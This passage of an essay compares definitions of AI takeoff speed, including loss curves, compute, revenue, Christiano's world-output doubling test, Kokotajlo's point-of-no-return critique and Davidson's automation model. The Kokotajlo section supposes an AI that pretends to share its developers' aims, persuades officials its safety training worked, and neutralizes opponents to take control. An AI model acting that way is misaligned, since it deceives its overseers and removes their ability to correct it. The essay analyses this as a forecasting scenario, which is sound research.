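From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on the index. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

The mismatch is reversed in 2026. According to Techkoll, METR found no break in ECI or in its own capability index to match the one in OpenAI's loss. If loss and ECI were two scales for the same quantity, a sudden break in one should appear at the same size in the other, unless noise hid it. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and that using it better can raise benchmark results with little change in loss.

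Loss curves are also hard to compare between companies. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in the same reply, but Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Techkoll reports METR's view that part of the difference may lie in the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. OpenAI's sevenfold figure and METR's twofold figure for Anthropic use different quantities and different base periods, so they don't show that OpenAI sped up more.

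### Computing power and revenue

Computing power has a natural unit, the arithmetic operation, and its scale has no ceiling. But the number of operations is a poor guide to ability, and anyone who judged progress by the size of training runs would have underestimated it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports an Anthropic co-founder as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

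Effective compute corrects for this by including algorithmic efficiency, which is hard to measure. Epoch AI finds that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or a little less than a doubling each year.

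Those estimates may differ partly because Patel and Han's largest training runs used only 10^19 operations. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. A claim that algorithms became four times better is therefore incomplete unless it gives the size of the training run.

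Revenue, in dollars a year, is a useful measure because customers pay for what AI does for them, not for its test scores. But it also changes with prices, sales efforts and market share. Todd notes that the industry's revenue seemed to accelerate because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow to the industry's rate now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Total revenue can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate. For example, if one company earns $20 billion and doubles its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue goes from $21 billion to $50 billion to $180 billion. Its yearly growth rises from 2.4-fold to 3.6-fold.

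### The pace of physical technology

The remaining candidate is the pace of technological progress outside the AI industry. Forethought describes the possible effect of AI on technology as "a century in a decade", or an average of ten years of progress per calendar year. The same average could come from steady progress at ten times the old pace, or from nine years at the old pace followed by 91 years' worth of progress in the tenth, which governments would find much harder to handle.

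In February 2026, Cotra proposed a similar measure with a more recent baseline, which is the average rate of discovery and improvement over the past 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline rate the fields would make in each calendar year after that.

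Cotra draws three curves. On the fast-takeoff curve, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months. Physical technology changes little during those months, then makes centuries of progress in months, weeks or even days. On the slow-takeoff curve, the feedback loop of AI improving AI also requires automating factories, chip production and other physical work. Technological progress therefore starts to speed up before AI can do all of the scientists' thinking, and the world becomes unrecognizable over a period of years. The third curve has no takeoff. AI either speeds up research modestly or keeps it at its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated.

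The differences matter because they determine how large an advantage a lead in AI gives. If technology advances at twice the old pace, a country that is six months ahead has a lead equal to one year of progress at the old pace. If it advances at 400 times the old pace, the same six months equal two centuries of progress, perhaps enough for that country to impose its will on everyone else.

Cotra's measure avoids the question of how intelligent a machine is, and unlike loss or ECI it describes changes that people outside the industry would notice. But it needs an average across fields, and choosing the weights takes judgment. If batteries improve at 20 times the old pace while spacecraft keep improving at the old pace, the equal-weighted average is 10.5, which describes neither field. The base period matters here too. If technology advanced faster in the middle of the twentieth century than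 in the past 20 years, Forethought's century in a decade would score more than ten on Cotra's scale. Large values are also hard to check, since nobody knows what two centuries of unaided human research would have produced.

A more practical problem is that, on the fast curve, the yardstick stays near one during the months when AI becomes superhuman. Anyone relying on it for warning would therefore find out late. The same might be true of Baumann's measure of AI's share of the economy.

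## Doublings of world output

The best-known economic definition of takeoff speed is Paul Christiano's 2018 criterion, which uses world output, a total economists already estimate, instead of an average across fields of technology. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

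The criterion doesn't mention AI. Christiano chose output because he thinks its growth is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. He expects very powerful AI to raise growth to perhaps 50% a year, probably some years before even more powerful AI raises it to 100%. If he is right, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that weaker ones have already disrupted.

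### Growth rates and a third outcome

Output that doubles in eight years grows by an average of 9% a year. The rate is 19% for a four-year doubling, 41% for a two-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Growth would have to be about six times as fast to double output in four years, and about five times as fast again to double it in one year.

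The two intervals can begin on any date, but they can't overlap, so growth during the one-year doubling doesn't count toward the four-year one.

A third possibility is that output never doubles in a year. Barnett's catalogue lists a version of this view as "no takeoff". Growth might stay near 3%, or it might speed up and then level off. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* cites Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to roughly 20–30% a year. At those rates output doubles every 2.6 to 3.8 years. If growth stopped rising there, the world would have transformative AI and output would repeatedly double within four years, but no one-year doubling would follow.

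Forecasters therefore need to say how they classify a permanently stagnant economy. Someone who gives slow takeoff a 60% chance and treats the other 40% as fast is counting that outcome as a fast takeoff.

### One accelerating curve

If world output follows a single hyperbolic curve, the exponent alone determines whether takeoff is slow. With output as Y and positive constants a and b, the hyperbolic equation dY/dt = aY^(1+b) has the solution

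Y = (ab(T − t))^(−1/b)

where T is the date at which output would become infinite. Each doubling multiplies the time remaining until T by 2^(−b), so each also takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before.

This implies that the doubling ending just as the first one-year doubling begins took 2^b years, and no earlier doubling was quicker. Takeoff is therefore slow exactly when 2^b is at most 4, that is, when b is at most 2.

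| b | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the doubling just before the first one-year doubling | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.68 | 1.5 years | Slow |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 years | Slow |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 years | Slow, at the limit |
| 3 | 0.125 | 8 years | Fast |

The first row uses a historical estimate. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) added random shocks to this curve and fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. He found that b was about 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If output followed such a curve, takeoff would be slow by a wide margin.

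Output doubled between 2000 and 2019. With b at 0.55 and no shocks, the next doublings would take about 13, 9, 6, 4, 3 and 2 years, then 16 months and 11 months. But a 13-year doubling requires average growth of about 5.5% a year, well above the current rate, so the world economy has already fallen behind this schedule. Roodman also points out that income per person in the United States has grown at a nearly constant rate for two centuries, which a hyperbola does not explain. His model's median date for infinite output is 2047. He takes this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than recent history suggests, and that it could grow enormously or collapse.

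The limit of b = 2 applies only if a and b stay constant, and AI might change either. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, a forum essay that models AI's growth in this way, keeps Roodman's exponent but estimates from 2021 revenue and investment figures that AI improves at roughly a hundred times the rate of human civilization. The essay calculates that if AGI arrived abruptly and all world output went into improving it, output would double in about 70 days and become infinite in about eight months. That takeoff would be fast if growth had not accelerated beforehand, even though b is only 0.55. The essay treats this as an upper bound on speed, because trying to spend that much on AI would drive up the price of chips and other inputs.

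The essay also simulates a gradual transition in which the exponent rises over time. In these simulations, growth in the year before the singularity is typically between 30% and 70%, and takeoff is slow in some runs and fast in others. The essay's final forecast gives a 50% chance that a four-year doubling precedes a one-year doubling, and a 75% chance that an eight-year doubling precedes a two-year doubling. These two tests can disagree only if growth departs from a single hyperbola, because on a single hyperbola both require a doubling no more than four times as long as the next one.

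### An economy in two parts

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* splits the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. In a reply beneath the piece, Christiano worked out what this split implies if AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that world output is human output plus AI output.

Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 100, because total output then grows from 200 to 400 over the next year. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1, so total output grew from 101 to 200 in those four years, just short of a doubling. In general, if AI output is multiplied by g each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 100/(g − 2).

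| Yearly multiple of AI output (g) | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of world output over the previous four years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | – | – | No one-year doubling ever |
| 2.5 | 200 | 185% | Slow |
| 3 | 100 | 98% | Borderline |
| 4 | 50 | 50% | Fast |
| 6 | 25 | 25% | Fast |

If human output also grows by 3% a year, the borderline rises from just under 3 to about 3.2. Quick progress in AI leads to a fast takeoff here because, as the table shows, faster-growing AI output is a smaller share of the economy when the first one-year doubling begins, and can have added less to output by then.

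Christiano's companion test, which requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, is harder to satisfy in this model than the four-and-one test. AI output must grow no more than about threefold every two years, or 1.7-fold a year (about 1.9-fold if human output grows by 3%). If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year, takeoff would be slow by the four-and-one test and fast by the eight-and-two test. *Hyperbolic takeoff* found the opposite, that the eight-and-two test was easier to satisfy.

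Recent revenue growth is at or above the borderline. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) puts 2025 growth at 200–300% for OpenAI (three to four times the previous year's revenue) and about 800% for Anthropic (nine times). In early May 2026, Anthropic was reportedly approaching annualized revenue of $45 billion. But that is less than 0.05% of world output, and what matters is the growth rate in the last few years before AI's output rivals everyone else's. If revenue tripled every year, it would take about seven years to grow from $45 billion to $100 trillion. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of output, since it includes money that AI companies pass on to suppliers and excludes the value customers get beyond the price.

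Christiano thinks the real economy will differ from this model in ways that make takeoff slower. The most important is that people and AI are complements: together they produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. Suppose AI output quadruples every year, which is fast in the table, but AI tools also raise human output by 10% a year. World output then grows by about 112% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so takeoff is slow. One kind of complementarity arises because people and AI handle different lengths of task well. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow. A reader replied that complementarity is low enough to ignore.

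He also expects physical capital to slow AI progress. Doubling the number of AI researchers would not double research output, because research also requires computers and large training runs. Investment has driven part of AI's recent growth, but it gets harder to multiply once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

Other effects could speed up takeoff. If companies assign most of their AI systems to AI research, progress could accelerate when those systems match the work of millions of people, long before they match the work of billions. Each additional AI system may also become more valuable as the systems improve. After weighing these effects, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. Almost all of that probability was for scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, so the increase did not mean he now expected AI to leap ahead without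 warning.

### Historical precedents

AI Impacts looked for cases in which world output had doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many. Its researchers took estimates of world output from Wikipedia, which had most of them from the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and checked how long output had taken to double at each date. They found two apparent cases, both in prehistory:

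- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years. It had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of agriculture, output doubled in 6,000 years. There is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

The second case rests on an extrapolation. Toward the end of the preceding period, output grew by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years. At that pace, the $1.8 billion of growth needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

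The industrial revolution is not on the list because, although world output grew much faster after it than before, the acceleration was spread over enough doublings to count as slow. In the two cases on the list, growth also accelerated more sharply than on Roodman's long-run curve. On a hyperbola, successive doublings of 6,000 and 1,000 years would imply an exponent of about 2.6, far above the 0.55 he fitted to the whole series.

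These precedents are weak evidence because estimates of output that far back appear to be little more than population estimates combined with an assumption that income per person hardly changed. Christiano originally meant his threshold to be more abrupt than any plausible precedent. He accepted that he had been wrong about this, though he suspected that better data would make the prehistoric accelerations look less abrupt.

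Recovery from a fall in output can also look like a takeoff. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. This case is left off the list only because an earlier doubling had taken place within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery. Similarly, if a war halved world output and the economy recovered within a year, the recovery would be a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it. That would meet the criterion for a fast takeoff even if AI had contributed nothing.

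### Several conditions in one

Takeoff is slow by Christiano's criterion only if several things happen in order. AI short of superintelligence must be useful enough to raise growth to about 19% a year. Companies must want to use it across the economy, and governments must let them. Superintelligence must then not arrive until the four-year doubling is complete, and eventually output must double in a single year. If there were five such conditions, each independent and 80% likely, the chance of all five would be 33%. They probably aren't independent, since a world that adopts AI quickly is likely to satisfy several of them together, but a slow takeoff is still less likely than any one of them.

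A takeoff can fail to be slow for largely unrelated reasons. Laws might keep AI out of hospitals and construction, AI might improve very suddenly, or growth might stay near its usual rate until AI kills everyone, as Yudkowsky expects. Two people who both give slow takeoff a 30% chance may therefore disagree about much else, including how quickly AI will improve.

An early date for superintelligence can be enough to make takeoff fast by Christiano's definition, and Kokotajlo has given this as a reason to expect a fast takeoff. He thinks output will double in a year or less once superintelligence exists, so takeoff can be slow only if weaker systems have already doubled the economy. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there is too little time for that.

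If the first one-year doubling begins in January 2030, a four-year doubling that finishes by then must begin by January 2026. If output grows by 3.1% in 2026, it must grow by about 25% in each of the next three years to complete the doubling. If growth is still 3.1% in 2027, output must grow by 37% a year in 2028 and 2029. If growth stays at 3.1% through 2028, output must grow by 82% in 2029 alone. If the same sequence of AI systems arrived ten years later, with the same gaps between them, companies would have a decade to adopt earlier systems. Takeoff might then be slow, even though the AI systems would improve just as quickly during it.

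This mixes speed with timelines, which most definitions of takeoff try to keep separate. A forecaster who comes to expect superintelligence sooner will usually have to raise the probability of a fast takeoff, even if their views on how AI systems improve haven't changed. Forecasts that use the criterion, such as the 57% for slow takeoff on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), therefore reflect judgments about both speed and timelines.

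### Lags and prices

World output might rise long after AI becomes capable of raising it. The electric motor, for example, did little for productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it. Reorganization can even reduce output at first, because it takes up workers and money that would otherwise produce goods. To use AI, companies may have to design and test new products and robots, and build factories. If this takes years, several generations of AI can arrive before the first has much effect on output, and their effects may then show up almost together.

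Measured output also depends on how statisticians combine different goods into one total. They have to weight each good by its price, and AI may change prices drastically. Suppose an economy produces 50 units of software and 50 units of housing, and every unit costs $1. In one year, AI cuts the price of software to $0.10, people buy 500 units of it, and the price and quantity of housing stay the same.

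| Prices used | Output before | Output after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | $50 + $50 = $100 | $500 + $50 = $550 | 450% |
| This year's | $5 + $50 = $55 | $50 + $50 = $100 | 82% |

This is a one-year doubling at last year's prices but not at this year's. Both calculations are legitimate, and statistical agencies often use an average of the two. A far larger technological change would barely alter the result at this year's prices. If software became 10,000 times as cheap and people bought 10,000 times as much, output would still grow by only about 100%, because housing would dominate the total.

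Christiano thinks it fairly likely that takeoff will be fast by some plausible measures of output and slow by others, mainly because they give different weight to AI research relative to other intellectual work. He imagines alien accountants who value each year's research by everything it will eventually make possible. By that measure, output would start rising earlier, while AI was still mostly improving AI, and he thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely. No statistical office keeps such accounts, and an outside observer would have to estimate the value of future technology before knowing what it was.

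### Losing control before growth accelerates

Kokotajlo's main objection would apply even if output were easy to measure. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that people forecasting AI risk should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to change how AI turns out. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but the two may require different abilities and follow those abilities after different delays. Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect them to arrive together and thinks the point of no return will probably come first.

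Part of his argument is that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be a bargain for a political faction that wants a brilliant strategist. Politics and war can also move faster than industry. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, while an economic transformation may have to wait for new factories and for established companies to lose their markets.

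An AI with harmful aims might not have to seize power openly. Kokotajlo suggests that it might only have to neutralize the people trying to stop it, who were a small group of researchers when he wrote. If its safety training had failed, for instance, it could help convince officials that the training had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already.

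He also describes how less independent AI could cause the same loss of control. A company or government that dismissed the risks might use AI to win the argument about them, or persuasive AI might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer solve the problem together. Rival powers might keep their best systems secret, so that research advanced quickly while little of it reached the market.

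Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on its old trend, and its growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Someone who waited for the economic data would have noticed European dominance about 150 years late. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy and takes seriously an objection to it from Christiano. The analogy does at least show that a lasting shift in power can come before any visible change in world growth.

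Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which he thinks Christiano's criterion gives the wrong answer. He judges takeoff speed by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether people have had smaller failures to learn from.

In the first scenario, new technology takes years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Profitable AI products have already made the public worried about AI, there have been plenty of warnings, and many projects are competing. One project then creates an AGI that only pretends to share its developers' aims. The AGI neutralizes its opponents before the earlier products have raised growth. AI research speeds up enormously soon afterwards, and output growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's criterion, but Kokotajlo calls it slow because people had a long and eventful period in which to see the danger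 coming.

In the second scenario, a government works with a leading technology company and takes over the country's major computing centers. The project scales up existing designs and creates a human-level AGI. The AGI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so it can't replace many workers, but it is clever enough to neutralize its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. The high cost, the shortage of computing power and the remaining restrictions then slow economic growth, and world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's criterion, although people had little warning before they lost control.

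The second scenario is a bigger problem for the criterion, because people might take the gradual growth as evidence that they still had time. The first matters less in practice, because a government that wrongly expected a fast takeoff would still benefit from having prepared early.

### Replies in defense of output

Christiano was not persuaded and, according to Kokotajlo's later review of his own essay, still expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He argues that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy one generation of AI and feel its economic effects in the months or years before a substantially better generation arrives.

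The revenue figures indicate that customers can adopt AI software very quickly, but world growth remains close to 3%. ABC News reports that the IMF sees the AI boom as offsetting damage from higher oil and gas prices. Those losses may therefore hide some of AI's contribution, but it is still far too small to put world output on course to double in four years. Quick adoption of software is also weak evidence of how long it would take to build robots and factories.

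Output has practical advantages over Kokotajlo's alternative. Nobody has to decide when a machine is as intelligent as a person, or which benchmark to use. Doublings don't depend on the currency, and estimates of output go back thousands of years. Kokotajlo concedes that his definition has no precise criteria for settling whether a takeoff was slow. He would rather refine a vague definition of the right thing than use a precise definition of the wrong one, but people can't easily bet on a vague definition or check a forecast against it.

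Rapid growth would be informative, even though slow growth doesn't rule out danger. Several years of growth at 19% a year would be far outside modern experience for the world as a whole, and governments would almost certainly notice. They might notice late, however, because a four-year doubling isn't complete until the fourth year ends, and statisticians then need time to collect and revise the figures.

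Forecasters could also give a number instead of a yes or no, by estimating the length of the shortest doubling completed before the first one-year doubling begins. This would keep more of the information in Christiano's idea. Under his criterion, takeoff is fast if that length is four years and one month and slow if it is three years and eleven months, though the two worlds are nearly the same. A world where it is fifteen years would be very different from both, but also counts as fast. Since Christiano placed almost all of his probability of a fast takeoff near the boundary, his forecast of this number would be far more informative than his 40–50% estimate.

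## From automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it

A takeoff shows up in world output only after companies have started using AI. Tom Davidson's 2023 definition avoids that delay by measuring what AI could do. Under this definition, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them.

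### What "could readily automate" means

Davidson uses "readily" to mean that organizations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that AI can take over the task, and that they could finish within a year if they made it a priority. An AI can't readily check insurance claims, for example, if insurers would first need five years to reorganize their records.

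To automate a task, AI must be able to perform it, and there must be enough computing power for AI to replace everyone who does it. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, an AI can perform half of all cognitive tasks but could not automate them, because there is only enough computing power to run one copy. If people write a billion emails a day, automating that work requires AI systems that can write more than a billion equally useful emails a day.

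Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it:

weight of a task = pay earned doing that task in 2020 ÷ pay earned doing all cognitive tasks in 2020

World output is about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it goes to workers. Davidson therefore values 20% of tasks at about $10 trillion a year. Because each task keeps its 2020 weight, falling prices don't distort this measure as they can distort AI's share of the economy.

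He calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary". One isolated success, such as self-driving vehicles, could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

Davidson thought people disagreed most about the stretch before human-level AI, but he also had a theoretical reason to start there. In a simple model in the *Takeoff speeds report*, human-level AI systems improve their own software until they double their total output of cognitive work. With twice the output, they would finish the next doubling in half the time if it required the same amount of work. Improvements usually get harder to find, so the pace rises with each doubling, but by less than a factor of two. A larger jump could happen on the way to human level. If cognitive output took a year to double just before human level and a week just after it, the pace would have risen 52-fold.

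Davidson concluded that a fast takeoff, if there is one, probably depends on a quick passage to human-level AI. He acknowledges that the argument is weaker if developers suddenly move much more computing power into AI research once they have human-level systems. His argument also treats "fast" as an abrupt change of pace. He still expected AI to go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year, so the period that Bostrom measures would also be short.

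### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which is how fast AI improves around human level, from impact takeoff, which is how fast its effects on the world grow. The time from 20% to 100% automation measures capabilities takeoff, because it depends on which tasks AI could automate, whether or not people let it do them. The *Takeoff speeds report* measures impact takeoff using world output, for example by the time it takes annual growth to rise from 5% to 20%.

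Either capabilities takeoff or impact takeoff can be faster. If AI improved within months but governments lifted restrictions on it over several decades, capabilities takeoff would be fast and impact takeoff slow. If each new generation of AI were easier to adopt than the last, impact could grow faster than capabilities. In the extreme case, AI has almost no economic effect because of regulation until a misaligned system takes power by force.

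Davidson expected impact takeoff to be slower than capability takeoff, provided that AI systems do what people intend. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to being able to automate all of them, but about ten years to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing more than 95%. The speed of impact takeoff can also differ by field. An AI that gave its owner overwhelming military power without speeding up technology would have a fast takeoff in military impact and a slow one in technological impact.

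Davidson thought impact probably mattered more, but he had more confidence in his forecasts of capabilities. A forecast of impact needs all the assumptions of a capabilities forecast, plus others about regulation, physical equipment and the work of fitting AI into existing businesses.

### Dividing a gap by a speed

The calculation has the form of a journey time:

length of takeoff = gap in effective compute ÷ average growth of effective compute

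The gap is how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that can perform every cognitive task than AI that can perform 20% of them, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For example, with a gap of four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, takeoff lasts four years if effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, and one year if it grows by four.

Growth would probably speed up, because AI would do more of the research as it improved. In a second illustration, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year while developers cross the first of the gap's four orders of magnitude, then by two, three and four a year for the others. The four stages take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, or 25 months in all, so the first quarter of the gap takes almost half the time. Dividing the gap by the average speed of 2.5 orders of magnitude a year would give only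 about 19 months, because that average doesn't account for the extra time developers spend at the slower speeds.

Davidson had little evidence about how much more computing power it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which implies a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in people suggested about two, but they don't account for the possibility that AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others, which would let it reach 20% long before 100%. On the other hand, partly automating a job is so awkward that AI able to do it readily might already be close to doing the whole job. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible.

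His model of how automation affects speed starts with AI taking over a share x of tasks. People move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies total output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the unautomated tasks limit total output. Under his best guess for the strength of this limit, unlimited AI labor could multiply output by at most 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, and automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8. The same reasoning applies to the yearly output of research, at least in the short run. In the full model, machinery and computing power for experiments impose further limits.

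Davidson's estimate changed considerably as he added detail:

- A simple calculation without automation gave 8 years, from a gap of four orders of magnitude and an average growth of half an order a year.
- The full model, still without automation, gave about 12 years because it included more obstacles to turning investment into progress.
- Automation reduced this to about 5 years.
- Ten thousand simulations with varying inputs had a median of about 3 years, partly because many of them had a smaller gap.

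His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, show how much the crossing time depends on the size of the gap and the speed of crossing it. A gap of one order of magnitude takes half a year to cross at two orders of magnitude a year, while a gap of eight takes 16 years at half an order of magnitude a year.

### The 2023 probabilities and later inputs

Davidson then adjusted the simulated results by hand. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly to allow for a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He also made takeoff about 30% longer overall, to allow for delays in deploying AI and for practical work such as gathering data. The table gives his approximate probabilities, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100. In the right-hand column, both thresholds refer to tasks in AI research, including chip design.

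| Takeoff shorter than | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | 3% |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The median rises from three years to five when the thresholds refer to AI research, although the forecast of AI progress is the same. He called these probabilities "still massively in flux", and they are best read as a record of his views in 2023. His simulations gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could automate everything.

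The original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, which now looks too low. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, which together make about 12-fold growth. The original settings also assumed that training AI that could do everything would take 10^36 operations, at the efficiency of early-2020s algorithms. If the systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research, the model implies a requirement of roughly 2 × 10^32.

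With both changes, the model's central date for full automation moves more than a decade earlier, from about 2040 to late 2028. The period between society waking up to AI's potential and full automation shortens by only a year or two, from about four years to two or three. Davidson had found a similar pattern when he tried a lower training requirement himself. The median date moved almost ten years earlier, to 2033, while the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

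### Problems with the marks

The list of tasks stays fixed even though the work people do changes. Davidson suggested that people may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. By a measure with 1700 weights, the world passed the 20% mark long ago without coming near human-level AI. A measure with 2020 weights could mislead in the same way if AI took over today's work while people moved into jobs that don't exist yet. The argument for a fixed list is that forecasts need a stable target, and updating the weights every year would change the target whenever people found new work.

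Because takeoff ends only when AI can do every cognitive task, its measured length depends heavily on the tasks AI learns last. If AI went from 20% to 95% of tasks in two years and needed another six for the rest, the takeoff would last eight years. By the simple formula above, however, research would already be running at least 20 times as fast after the first two. Davidson expected the final tasks to be automated quickly, because AI that did 90% of cognitive work would speed up AI research and attract enormous investment, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. Forecasters could address the problem by also giving the time from 20% to 80% or 95%.

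The model's code also derives the requirements for tasks below the 20% mark from the size of the gap above it. If a user decides that the last tasks need 1,000 times as much effective compute and leaves the requirement for 20% unchanged, the requirement for automating 5% falls by a factor of about 12, and investors in the model recognize AI's importance about two and a half years sooner. This is odd, because evidence that the hardest tasks need more compute shouldn't by itself lower the requirements for the easiest ones.

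More fundamentally, nobody observes what AI "could" automate. Companies would have to spend up to a year reorganizing their work to find out. In a three-month takeoff, AI would be able to automate all cognitive work before they had confirmed that it could automate a fifth. Revenue is a poor substitute because many companies have yet to adopt what AI can already do. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that its capability measures are mostly not straightforward to observe and risk relying on "made-up concepts derived from a growth model".

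For people who object to the 20% mark, Davidson offered a description that needs only the end mark. It gives the median doubling times in his simulations at various points before AI could automate everything:

| Years before full automation | Software efficiency | Computing power per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
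| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

Researchers can at least estimate the quantities in the first two columns as they change. The figures for world output almost certainly show it growing too fast, because in the model, companies deploy AI without delay.

The definition has problems, but it starts measuring takeoff while people still do most cognitive work, and it doesn't require AI to reach human level in every ability at once. It also lets two forecasters who expect takeoffs of one year and ten years check whether they disagree about the gap, the growth of investment or the effect of automation on research.

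### Task shares in GATE

Epoch AI uses the same idea in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, traces both GATE and Davidson's model to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computing power needed to train human-level AI.

In *GATE*, the effective compute used to train and run AI determines what share of tasks AI can automate and how much work it can do on each. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into chips, data centers and research, which increases effective compute again. The share of automated tasks changes throughout the simulation, so a user can measure the time between any two shares, not just 20% and 100%.

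In Davidson's model, investment accelerates once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that maximizes the present value of people's consumption, and users can make the planner uncertain about how much compute automation will require. GATE also adds costs for expanding factories and computing capacity quickly, which slow AI's effect on output. It offers two extremes for workers displaced by AI, who either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labor force for good.

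Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* has a fixed list of tasks, although new ones could appear as automation proceeds. *GATE* also leaves out differences between manual and cognitive work that might make some tasks much harder to automate. When automation in *GATE* reaches 100%, AI can do every task on the list, but by then people may be earning their living from work that isn't on it.

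## From automated coding to superintelligence

Davidson's model and *GATE* count tasks across the whole economy, whereas the AI Futures Project tracks only AI research. It divides takeoff into named milestones between automated programming and superintelligence. The project chose AI research because automating it would make every later milestone arrive sooner.

### The milestones behind *AI 2027*

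In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, imagined a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. In a companion forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, defined four milestones for the story:

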